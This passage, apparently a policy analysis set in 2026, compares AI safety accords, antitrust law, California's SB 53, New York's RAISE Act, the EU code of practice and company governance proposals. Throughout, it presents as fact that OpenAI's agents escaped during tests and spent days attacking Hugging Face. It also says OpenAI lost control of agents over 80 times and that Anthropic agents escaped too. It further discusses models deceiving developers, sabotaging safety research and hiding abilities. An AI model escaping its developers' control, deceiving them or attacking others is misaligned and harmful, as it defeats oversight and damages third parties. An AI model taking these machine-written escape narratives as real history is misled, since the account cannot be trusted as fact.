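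Private lawsuits are also possible, and OpenAI already faces a class action over its models' attack on Hugging Face. Such suits could make the audits less useful to the public. A report listing a company's weaknesses would be valuable evidence for a plaintiff, so the company's lawyers will want to keep it private or have it worded gently. Ball's proposal to shield audited developers from some lawsuits would weaken that motive, but it would also weaken liability.

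The most practical criticism of the accord is that it needs rules for auditors, because those who do the job properly will otherwise lose business to those who don't. An auditor who might get some of the work makes this argument in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026). Audit firms would presumably benefit from such rules, but the Gujarat trial supports the argument. Before 31 December, while most of the contracts are presumably still unsigned, the task force could ask for someone other than the developers to assign and pay the auditors.

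### When rivals set standards together

The six companies also promised to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Huang told reporters that developers were "moving together as one". Such language worries antitrust lawyers because the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and people who lose money because of one can sue for three times their losses.

When competitors write a safety standard together, courts generally weigh its benefits against the harm to competition rather than treat it as automatically illegal. A shared method for testing whether a model can help make a chemical weapon should pass easily. An agreement to train more slowly or postpone releases is a much greater legal risk because, like a cartel, it keeps products from customers.

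A pacing agreement between developers may violate antitrust law even if its intentions are good. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a society of engineers had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous structures. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because the Sherman Act does not let competitors decide that competition itself is bad for the public. The argument for pacing, that competition makes developers careless, is uncomfortably similar.

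The companies also get little legal protection from the fact that the president hosted the meeting. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies that had propped up the price of petrol pointed out that federal officials had known about the scheme and encouraged it. The Court held that such informal approval gave them no immunity.

Antitrust law also guards against the opposite danger, that companies will agree to limit their safety measures. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the main American carmakers of conspiring for years not to compete in developing pollution controls. The carmakers settled without admitting it. If AI developers agree on a minimum safety standard, it could likewise become the most that any of them does, since a company that went further would bear a cost its rivals had agreed to avoid.

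The September accord probably carries little antitrust risk, because it deals with controls and audits and leaves each company free to go as fast as it likes. The second step of Amodei's plan, in which developers agree to limit the speed of progress, would be harder to reconcile with antitrust law, which is why he asked for the government's help. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance that it does not intend to challenge an arrangement, but that would not stop a customer or competitor from suing. Congress could grant an exemption, or it could set the limit itself so that the companies would be obeying a law instead of making a deal. Until it does either, antitrust law gives developers a good reason to keep their joint standards modest, and an excuse if they would have preferred modest standards anyway.

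### The Dumfries House Principles

King Charles invited people with a stake in AI to Dumfries House in Scotland in the autumn of 2026. After two months of negotiation, several developers signed ten principles in early December. The Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit that holds conferences on relations between Britain and the United States, drafted them. According to LaCasse, the signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, so at least one major developer signed these principles but not the American accord.

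The principles are much broader than the accord. Their main aims are to protect the environment and to make sure that AI serves people. Developers are to build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design" and keep humans in control of them. Other principles concern prudence, fairness and human dignity. The King said there had been "robust debate, and on occasion, disagreement" in reaching them, though companies would probably not object in public to a principle such as fairness.

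Commitments worded this way are almost impossible to break. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the principles, saying that AI should be a tool and not a "fully autonomous" entity that people might lose control of. But every developer sells agents that act on their own for hours, and each can say a human is still in control because somebody could, in theory, switch them off. Those who scored the 2023 commitments had the same trouble with the promise to protect children.

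A vague text can still have some influence. Baum's intrinsic measures work by changing what people in the industry consider normal, and an employee who objects to a secretive release can now point to the company's signed promise to be transparent by design. This depends on staff knowing about the principles and managers being embarrassed to hear them quoted. LaCasse reports that it is unclear whether the principles bind the signatories.

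The three arrangements of 2026 differ most in who could catch a company breaking them:

| | June testing framework | September accord | Dumfries House Principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the text public? | The order is, the framework is not | Yes | Yes |
| What does a company have to do? | Offer covered models to the government for up to 30 days | Set up four layers of controls and audits | Follow ten general principles |
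| Is there a deadline? | Before release to trusted partners | 31 December and 31 January | None reported |
| Who can check? | Officials with access to classified tests | The company's auditor and board, and the public in part | Nobody in particular |
| What happens after a breach? | Nothing stated, but export controls are possible | Nothing stated | Unclear |

The public is therefore least able to check the arrangement with the strongest enforcement. The government can test a covered model itself, which gives better evidence than any company report, and it has shown that it can take a model off the market. But voters and rival developers have to trust that officials are using both powers sensibly. The accord is easier for outsiders to follow, but a company that breaks it risks only embarrassment.

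The parties to each agreement could borrow from the other agreements without a new law. The White House could publish the testing framework with the classified thresholds removed, and say which companies had taken part. The six signatories of the accord could release the auditor's summary of each audit once they had fixed any weakness that a hacker could use. The companies that signed at Dumfries House could each list what they will do under every principle and by when, much as Anthropic has done for its 2023 commitments, so that critics could hold them to specific promises.

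## Laws that hold companies to safety rules they help write

A company that breaks the September 2026 accord or the Dumfries House Principles faces no stated penalty. California, New York and the European Union have attached penalties to similar promises. In this kind of co-regulation, the law requires a developer to have a safety framework and lists what it must cover. The company writes the framework, and a public authority can act if the company doesn't follow it. Legislators therefore don't need to know the best test for a dangerous model. But the risk of a fine may lead companies to promise less.

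### California's SB 53

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risks. These are risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. It might do so by helping someone make a biological weapon, for example, or by escaping its developer's control.

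The framework must describe how the company approaches ten topics, including which capabilities it treats as dangerous, what it does when a model has them, how it uses outside assessors, and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. The law sets no minimum standard for any of the ten, so a company could apparently comply by explaining that it seldom uses outside assessors.

A company can be fined up to $1 million per violation if it doesn't follow its own framework, publish a required document or report an incident, or if it makes a materially false statement about its compliance. Only the state's Attorney General can sue. A company with $40 billion in yearly revenue takes in $1 million about every 13 minutes, so the fine alone would seldom outweigh the value of an earlier release. Companies could even treat it as a fee for breaking the rule, as parents did with the fine at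 the Haifa day-care centres.

A company can also change the rule instead of breaking it, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Anthropic could still have narrowed its insider-security rule just before releasing Claude Opus 4, as long as it explained why. The law is unclear about which version binds a company that has changed its framework but not yet published the change.

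SB 53 is stricter about the timing of safety reports. A large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments no later than the day it releases a new frontier model. Google excused its late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro by calling the release "experimental". Under SB 53, that excuse would be valid only if the main purpose of the release was to develop or evaluate the model.

An earlier draft, analysed by the California State Assembly, would have required yearly outside audits from 2030. A later analysis by the California Legislature lists amendments that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed risk assessments of internal use from the public reports. Companies now send summaries of those assessments confidentially to the state's Office of Emergency Services, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

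The law helps insiders expose a breach. Employees who assess or manage the risk of serious incidents can go to the Attorney General, and the company may not retaliate. If an employee shows that speaking up contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. These protections might have helped the two OpenAI employees whose warnings about monitoring went unheeded. The protections do not cover contractors, and whistleblowers get no share of the penalty, though Braithwaite thought they should.

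### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project argued that the rating required OpenAI to introduce safeguards against a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI did not appear to have done so.

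OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report published with the model. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this kind of autonomy, but said it had no definitive way to measure it. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that had sponsored SB 53, thought the original wording was clear.

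Whoever is right, the dispute shows how much a company can gain by drafting its rules loosely. OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it, and published the interpretation on the day it became relevant. To win in court, the state would have to show that OpenAI had misread its own document, and a vaguer framework would be even harder to enforce.

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. It lets a company choose its own plan and change it, as long as the company follows the plan and is honest about it. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating, and no penalty has become public.

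### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed its own law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. That version would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a standard that companies could not set for themselves. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace all of it with California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The compromise mostly follows California's text and drops both the ban and a requirement for outside audits. It also cuts the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

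The final Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is still somewhat stricter than SB 53. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened, while SB 53 allows 15 days from discovery. New York State Senate's *S. 8828* also requires a framework to describe "in detail" how a company "handles" each topic, whereas SB 53 requires it to describe only how the company "approaches" each one. A court could use that difference against a company whose framework mostly states aspirations.

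New York is also creating a permanent regulator. A new office in its Department of Financial Services will receive the reports and can write further rules on reporting and publication, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Large developers fund the office and must register before developing or operating a frontier model in the state. Registration is not a licence, because developers only have to supply details such as names, addresses, owners and contacts. The penalty for failing to file is up to $1,000 a day.

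The office will need more staff to do much checking. It made its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). Registration opened on 10 November (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). A week later the state's Attorney General, Letitia James, announced a separate unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). A small office that reads companies' reports can't match the frequent inspections that kept plants to their promises in Short and Toffel's study.

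Congress could also override state laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and Wiley notes that the RAISE Act is in tension with the Trump administration's efforts to replace differing state laws with a federal one.

### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose AI since August 2025. Companies whose models pose a "systemic risk" must assess and reduce it, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. The code of practice sets out specific measures for meeting the Act's general duties, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

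Breaking the AI Act is an offence, but breaking the code is not one in itself, because the code is voluntary. Until official technical standards are ready, signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, while other companies have to show it another way. The Commission has told companies outside the code to expect more requests for information. It can also take a signatory's commitments into account when it sets a fine. Signing therefore makes a company's legal position more predictable but doesn't protect it from penalties.

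The safety chapter goes well beyond the American laws. A signatory has to define in advance how much risk it will accept, and may develop, release or use a model only if the risk stays within that limit. It also normally has to let independent evaluators test the model. These measures address the voluntary frameworks' serious weakness in defining acceptable risk. The company still proposes the limit, but the Commission can object if it is too loose.

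Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter and objected to the rest as harmful to innovation. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Alibaba and DeepSeek were not among the first signatories either. All of these companies must still obey the Act if they offer covered models in the European Union.

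Outsiders can't easily check whether signatories keep to the code. A company sends its framework to the Commission's AI Office, but has to publish a summary only if this helps to assess or reduce the risk. Mistral signed the code, yet the Future of Life Institute found no safety framework at the company in June 2026. Mistral may have sent one to the Commission, it may think none of its models is covered, or it may be in breach.

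On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict a model's availability or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company with $40 billion in revenue, 3% is $1.2 billion, or 1,200 times California's maximum for one violation.

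| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforceable from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2026 |
| Who sees the framework? | The public | The public | The Commission, and the public in part |
| Minimum content | List of topics | List of topics, in detail | The code's measures or an adequate alternative |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
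| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million |

### The planned European investigations

OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face has become the first serious test of these powers. The AI Office began asking OpenAI and Anthropic about their escaped agents in October 2026 (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). The Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December or slip to January, according to Bloomberg (cited in Stanciuc, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 2026). Officially, it has only asked the companies for information, including whether the agents had hit any organisations based in the European Union, and is assessing their replies.

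Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development on a model before it goes on the market, and both companies' agents escaped during tests. The people who described the Commission's plans to Bloomberg thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

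The Act supports arguments on both sides. It requires companies to deal with systemic risks from a model's development as well as its use, which would mean little if everything before release were exempt. The Commission's guidelines also treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run. This argument for applying the Act before release is stronger if the escaped model was a version of one already on sale than if it was an experiment that OpenAI never meant to sell. The exemption doesn't cover testing "in real world conditions", but that phrase refers to planned trials outside the laboratory, and the agents' escape was unplanned.

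OpenAI could also object that its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, before the Commission could impose fines. The underlying duties, however, had applied for almost a year.

If the exemption covers these tests, Europe's largest penalties will mostly apply only once a model is released. The American state laws would then be broader in one respect, because they require a developer's framework to cover internal use of its models. A narrow reading of the exemption would let the Commission act before a dangerous model reaches customers, but could also bring much ordinary research under its supervision.

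### Why the lawsuits against OpenAI do not rest on SB 53

Two lawsuits in California concern the Hugging Face hack. In one, the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI on 29 September 2026. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, quotes LASST's argument that OpenAI "is responsible for the conduct of its agents". According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the complaint relies on California's computer crime law and on a section of its Civil Code that bars the defence that an AI "autonomously caused the harm". Duball links the case and the bar on that defence to SB 53, but SB 53 contains no such rule, and only the Attorney General can sue under it. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

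When California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, he brought the case under the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, though he could have used SB 53. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of having "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which sounds much like the offence that SB 53 created.

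Those laws offer stronger remedies. SB 53 provides only a fine, whereas Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the harm and give up profits (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). He is also seeking $2,500 per violation. At that rate, it would take 400 violations to reach $1 million, SB 53's maximum for a single violation, but California courts have sometimes counted a misleading statement as a separate violation for each person it reached.

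SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report the attack, in which hundreds of agents targeted Hugging Face for about two and a half days. The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control count only if someone dies or is injured, and a third kind requires catastrophic harm, such as a billion dollars of damage. The late amendments had limited some of these categories to events that cause actual harm. The fourth kind is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Without injuries or damage on that scale, only the fourth kind could apply to the attack.

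OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during tests. The complaint accuses the company of refusing to give details and of answering subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted documents. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major developer faces. If that is true, regulators will miss most of the warnings under a law that requires companies to report such events only when someone gets hurt. The Commission is better placed to get answers, because it can fine a company for withholding information about a model.

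### Whether companies promise less

The lawsuit gives companies a reason to be careful about what they publish. Bonta argues in part that OpenAI had assured the public it monitored its models and tested them in secure environments. A company that had said nothing about its tests would have been harder to accuse of misleading anyone.

An example with invented numbers shows when this matters. Suppose a promise is worth $20 million to a company because it attracts customers and staff. There is a 30% chance that the company will later want to break the promise and a 50% chance that someone could then prove the breach, in which case bad publicity would cost the company $50 million. The expected cost is $7.5 million, so the promise is worth making. A $1 million fine raises the expected cost to $7.65 million, and the promise is still worth making. A $1.2 billion fine raises it to $187.5 million.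 The company would then either drop the promise or fulfil the law's purpose by making sure that it never had to break it.

On this reasoning, the American laws are too weak to make companies promise much less, while European fines could do so. The changes that the leading developers made to their frameworks before and after the European duties began in August 2025 show no simple retreat:

| | Before August 2025 | Afterwards |
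|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Tested less often, added a weapons threshold, protected against fewer insiders | Dropped the duty to pause, added risk reports and outside reviews |
| Google DeepMind | Made some measures depend on rivals | Covered more kinds of risk, raised its security standard |
| OpenAI | Allowed itself to lower requirements if a rival did, stopped covering persuasion | Read its rule on safeguards narrowly for GPT-5.3-Codex |

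Laws that hold companies to their own safety rules might lead them to write weaker ones. The best evidence for this is that the leading American developers retreated from their pledges to pause at about the time SB 53 took effect. But Anthropic blamed competition, and a $1 million fine is a poor explanation for abandoning a promise that could have cost it billions. Companies were also loosening their rules well before the laws could punish them, and Google's later changes mostly made its rules stricter. This comparison covers only three companies, and they knew years in advance that such laws were likely, so they may already have weakened their promises in anticipation.

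A company can also keep its ambitious promises in a voluntary document, separate from the one it writes to comply with the law. In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 and described its separate Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. Two months later it removed the duty to pause from the voluntary policy. Separating the documents lets a company experiment with stricter rules without legal risk, but regulators may be unable to enforce the promises people care about most. Comparing the two documents would show which promises a company is willing to be held to in court.

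SB 53 also does little about the collective action problem. It holds each company to its own framework, so a company that promises more than its rivals takes on a legal risk that they avoid. If Anthropic's framework and Cohere's much thinner one were both binding, Anthropic would have far more ways to break the law.

A common minimum would remove that disadvantage, and some developers seem to want one. In August 2026, a month after its models attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI said that SB 53 should go further, although it had lobbied against the bill a year earlier. An expert told Fortune (2026) that the request might also protect OpenAI's lead by creating obstacles for competitors. Both motives are plausible, and a rule that applied only to the largest developers would create fewer obstacles for smaller competitors.

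The European code comes closest to setting a minimum level of safety, because a signatory can't satisfy it by promising nothing. New York's office can demand more reports from developers but appears to have no power to set the level of safety they must reach. It could, however, use its reporting powers to make companies list every promise they had weakened since their last framework, which would make it easy to see whether the law was leading them to weaken their commitments.

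## Who should take part: surveys, consultations and company proposals

AI developers helped draft the European code, lobbied over SB 53 and discussed the White House testing framework with officials in private. Governments include them because they know the technology best and are more likely to follow rules they accept. But this can lead to what scholars call capture. A regulator that deals with the same few companies for years may come to share their views, and some of its officials may hope to work for them.

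### Public interest groups as a safeguard against capture

Ayres and Braithwaite realised that responsive regulation makes capture more likely. The frequent meetings that build trust also help a company win over the inspector, as does the inspector's discretion to forgive. Rotating inspectors between industries or taking away their discretion would make capture harder, but would also undo the cooperation.

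In Scholz's pollution example, a company that evades the rules saves $1 million a year if the agency stays flexible anyway. Capturing the agency is therefore worth up to $1 million a year to the company. The company can do this without bribes, by hiring former officials or praising the agency to the politicians who set its budget.

Ayres and Braithwaite proposed giving a public interest group the right to see everything the regulator sees, to take part when the regulator and the company negotiate, and to take the company to court if the regulator will not. For workplace safety, the group could be a trade union. A company would then gain little by capturing only the regulator, because the group could still sue.

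The company might capture the group as well. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed making groups compete for the role, so that a rival could expose and replace one that had become too friendly with the company. This requires rival groups with enough money and expertise to do the job. A group can also be too hostile. If it sues a company that has admitted a fault and started to fix it, other companies will not admit theirs.

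AI has few such groups, and some have links to the companies. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and the institute's index has ranked Anthropic first in every edition. Outside experts assign the grades, and other scorecards also place Anthropic near the top, so Anthropic's ranking is not evidence of bias. But a government choosing a group to watch over AI developers would want to know about these links.

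Sharing everything the regulator sees would be harder in AI than in workplace safety, because some test results could help a terrorist. A group's representatives might need security clearances and might have to read the most sensitive results in a government office.

None of the 2026 agreements gives a public interest group all three rights. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the testing framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy non-profit, objected: "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Beier and MacCarthy (2026) call in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* for rules that include civil society and give a voice to the people AI affects.

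### What experts and the public told surveys

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler et al., 2023) reports a survey of experts on what companies trying to build AGI should do. The survey ran in April and May 2023, shortly before the White House commitments. Of the 92 people invited from AI companies, universities, non-profits and elsewhere, 51 responded. They rated 50 statements, each recommending a practice, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

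On average, 85% of respondents agreed with each statement and fewer than 5% disagreed. Almost all (98%) agreed that companies should assess risks before releasing a model, test it for dangerous capabilities and have third parties audit it. Support was weaker for practices that involve competitors. Notifying other labs had the lowest average score, 0.4, and letting other labs scrutinise a company's models scored 0.7. The statement about avoiding jumps in capability drew the most disagreement, 16%. So even among these experts, consensus was weakest on some of the practices closest to pacing.

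Company staff were the most supportive, with an average of 1.54, compared with 1.36 for civil society and 1.16 for academics. Schuett and colleagues chose people for their expertise in safety and governance, so the company respondents were probably not typical of their colleagues, and their ratings do not show that AI companies were keener on safety than their critics. The statistical test also treated every rating as a separate observation, although each person gave dozens, so the difference looks more certain than it is. The researchers asked what companies should do, not what the law should require, so an employee could agree with all 50 statements and still oppose a law that imposed any of them.

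The Pew Research Center came closer to that question in 2024, when it surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts. It found that 59% of the public and 55% of the experts had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Among the experts, 60% of those at universities lacked confidence, compared with 39% of those at private companies. However, 62% of the public and 53% of the experts also had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. Most people in both groups still worried more that regulation would not go far enough than that it would go too far.

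In a 2025 Gallup survey of 3,128 American adults, 80% wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if that slowed development, while 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. Respondents could not choose rules written by the industry as an alternative. Both polls predate the summer of 2026, when AI agents broke into other companies' systems, so opinion may have changed since.

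The open letter that more than 1,100 employees signed in 2026 shows that many people inside the companies want the government to help create a way to slow AI development. But only people who agreed with the letter signed it, so an anonymous survey of all staff at the same companies, with separate questions on voluntary and legal limits, would be more informative.

### Drafting the European code of practice

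The European Union tried to involve far more people than the White House did. Nearly 1,000 companies, academics, campaign groups and others joined the drafting of its code of practice in September 2024. They worked in four groups under independent chairs, including Yoshua Bengio. The chairs published drafts in November, December and March and took comments on each. The final version appeared on 10 July 2025, more than two months late.

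Developers also had separate workshops with the chairs because, the Commission said, developers would have to follow the code. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, complained in 2025 that this gave the largest technology companies privileged access. Most other participants had to make their case in large online meetings, where they voted on which questions the chairs should answer.

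Early drafts of the code required every signatory to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination. The third draft moved it to a list of additional risks for companies to consider. Reporters Without Borders then quit the process, objecting that the code neglected the public's right to reliable information. The final version specifies four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other risks.

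Companies complained too, including Meta, whose head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, called the draft requirements unworkable in February 2025. Meta later refused to sign the code. Complaints from both sides do not prove the result was balanced, since one side may have lost much more than the other. Campaigners for fundamental rights lost a good deal between the second draft and the third. People worried about catastrophic risks did better, because the final code kept limits on acceptable risk and a general requirement for outside evaluation.

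It is unclear how much the separate workshops contributed. The chairs may have narrowed the list because developers asked them to, or because they thought other European laws dealt better with discrimination. A public record that matched each change to the comments in which participants requested it would help to settle this. Future consultations could keep one with little effort, although companies might then save their most important requests for private conversations.

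### What five companies proposed

The largest developers have also published their own plans. Three appeared in June 2026: Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework*, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* and Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*. Mark Zuckerberg gave Meta's view in *The Future is for Everyone* in August. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026), which compares all five companies, dates Microsoft's main proposal to 2023.

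| | Who would oversee developers? | Who would check their models or conduct? | Could anyone block a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A government agency | Outside evaluators | Yes, in one of several possible ways |
| OpenAI | A federal testing centre | The centre and yearly outside auditors | No |
| Google | An industry-funded body under federal supervision | Audit firms | Not explicitly |
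| Microsoft (2023) | A new licensing regulator | Outside testers, as part of licensing | Yes, by refusing a licence |
| Meta | Its own board | The board, while officials see unfinished models | Only the board |

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in July that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind basically agreed on a rough framework that includes outside testing. Their plans differ much more on what happens after a bad test result.

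Anthropic warns of "evaluator shopping", in which a developer looks for the least demanding evaluator. It suggests that the government rate evaluators, and says highly rated ones "could be randomly assigned" to developers, particularly when the stakes are high. Unless a government did this, each developer would hire its own evaluator. Anthropic also mentions paying evaluators from a common fund. Random assignment and central payment were two of the four changes that made auditors honest in the Gujarat trial. Anthropic's framework has no direct equivalent of the trial's surprise repeat measurements, though the company hopes a government agency will eventually do evaluations itself.

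In one version of Anthropic's plan, the choice of evaluator could be decisive. To prevent abuse of power, the agency would not be allowed to act on its own assessment of a model's risk. It could block further releases only for specific reasons, such as a missing report, an evaluator without enough access, or a finding by the developer or evaluator that the risk of catastrophe was significant. If the developer and a lenient evaluator both called a dangerous model safe, the agency might have no grounds to stop it.

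OpenAI would give the government less power over releases. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre, would eventually have to evaluate the most capable models before release, but could only recommend changes. The developer would publish the findings and its response, and could then release the model anyway. It could also release the model if CAISI missed its deadline, so a government could weaken the system just by understaffing the centre.

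The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI A Markup* points out that the blueprint relies on measurements that do not exist yet, and that CAISI would develop them with the companies it measures. A company could influence its result at that stage without pressuring an evaluator, for instance by arguing for a test its models pass easily. OpenAI also wants federal law to override state laws on the same risks, and the institute warns that the state laws could disappear before the federal system works.

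OpenAI's position became firmer after its agents attacked Hugging Face. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, called for mandatory national rules and shared standards for when development should slow or stop. He also endorsed California bills on outside assessors and auditors, and said OpenAI had reconsidered some bills it had not supported before.

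Google proposes a "frontier AI regulatory organization" (FARO), which companies would fund and a federal agency would supervise. Its board would combine independent directors with industry representatives. Audit firms would at first check only whether each company followed its own safety framework. They would work from a fixed set of documents, let the company respond to problems before finalising the report, and send it confidentially to the FARO. Each of these rules has a reasonable purpose, such as protecting trade secrets, but together they mean that the public would not learn what the auditors found and the auditors might never examine a model directly.

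Google also proposes separate regulation for the most advanced models, while everyday uses of AI would mostly fall under existing law. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* objects that this lets a company help decide which harms deserve special attention. The European code's drafters made the same kind of decision when they moved discrimination off the main list, but campaign groups could at least see the drafts and object.

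Meta is the most opposed to delay. Zuckerberg writes that even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable" and that holding American releases back by a month could put the country's leadership at risk. He would instead give the government copies of models during training, along with engineers to help it fix security flaws. This could give officials more warning than a 30-day review of a finished model, but they would have no power to act on what they found, and Meta's directors would approve the safety criteria for each release. His essay does not mention outside audits, although seven weeks later he signed an accord that requires them.

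Some of these positions suit the companies that hold them. A company trying to catch up has the most to lose from a mandatory wait, and any company operating nationwide would rather follow one law than fifty. But self-interest does not explain every position, because Anthropic supports two measures that would cost it money. It wants states to keep their own laws unless Congress passes something at least as strict as Anthropic's framework, and it wants fines that grow with a company's worldwide revenue.

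### The proposed standards body

In July 2026 Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry regulator in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, and the idea later gained support. He wanted a body like FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers. The federal government would oversee it, and industry would provide most of its funding. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, but he did not mention seats for consumers, workers or campaign groups.

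Under Hassabis's plan, developers would at first volunteer their most capable models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. The body would gradually write its own secret tests so that companies could not train their models to pass them. Hassabis also suggested that it could coordinate a slowdown if necessary. He told Axios that he hoped to have it running by the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Peers reports in *Hassabis’ AI Standards Idea Gets Support* that Sam Altman, Satya Nadella and several investors praised the plan.

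OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies now planned to set it up without government oversight. They hoped to launch it by early 2027 under the provisional name Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

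Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the companies had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order did not get enough support inside the administration. Li Jia, writing for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, adds that Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang had publicly opposed the idea, and that the White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first. Zuckerberg and Huang signed the September accord a few days later, perhaps partly because it promised audits but created no standards body.

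Losing federal oversight changes the plan more than the comparison with FINRA suggests. Unlike with FINRA, no law would make membership in the proposed authority compulsory, and Stan notes that the companies have not said how it would enforce its rules. A slowdown coordinated by the authority would also carry more antitrust risk than one ordered by the government.

The authority could still do useful work by certifying auditors and writing common rules for reporting incidents, as planned. Its independence would depend on its leaders. Li reports that possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though the organisers had not approached everyone on their list. Barnes and Christiano are experts in testing AI, and the field is so small that people with the right skills often have ties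 to the companies or to the organisations that evaluate them. The authority could limit the influence of these ties by publishing them and barring people from decisions about companies they have worked for. Public interest groups on its board could check that it did so.

### Staff, auditors, insurers and investors

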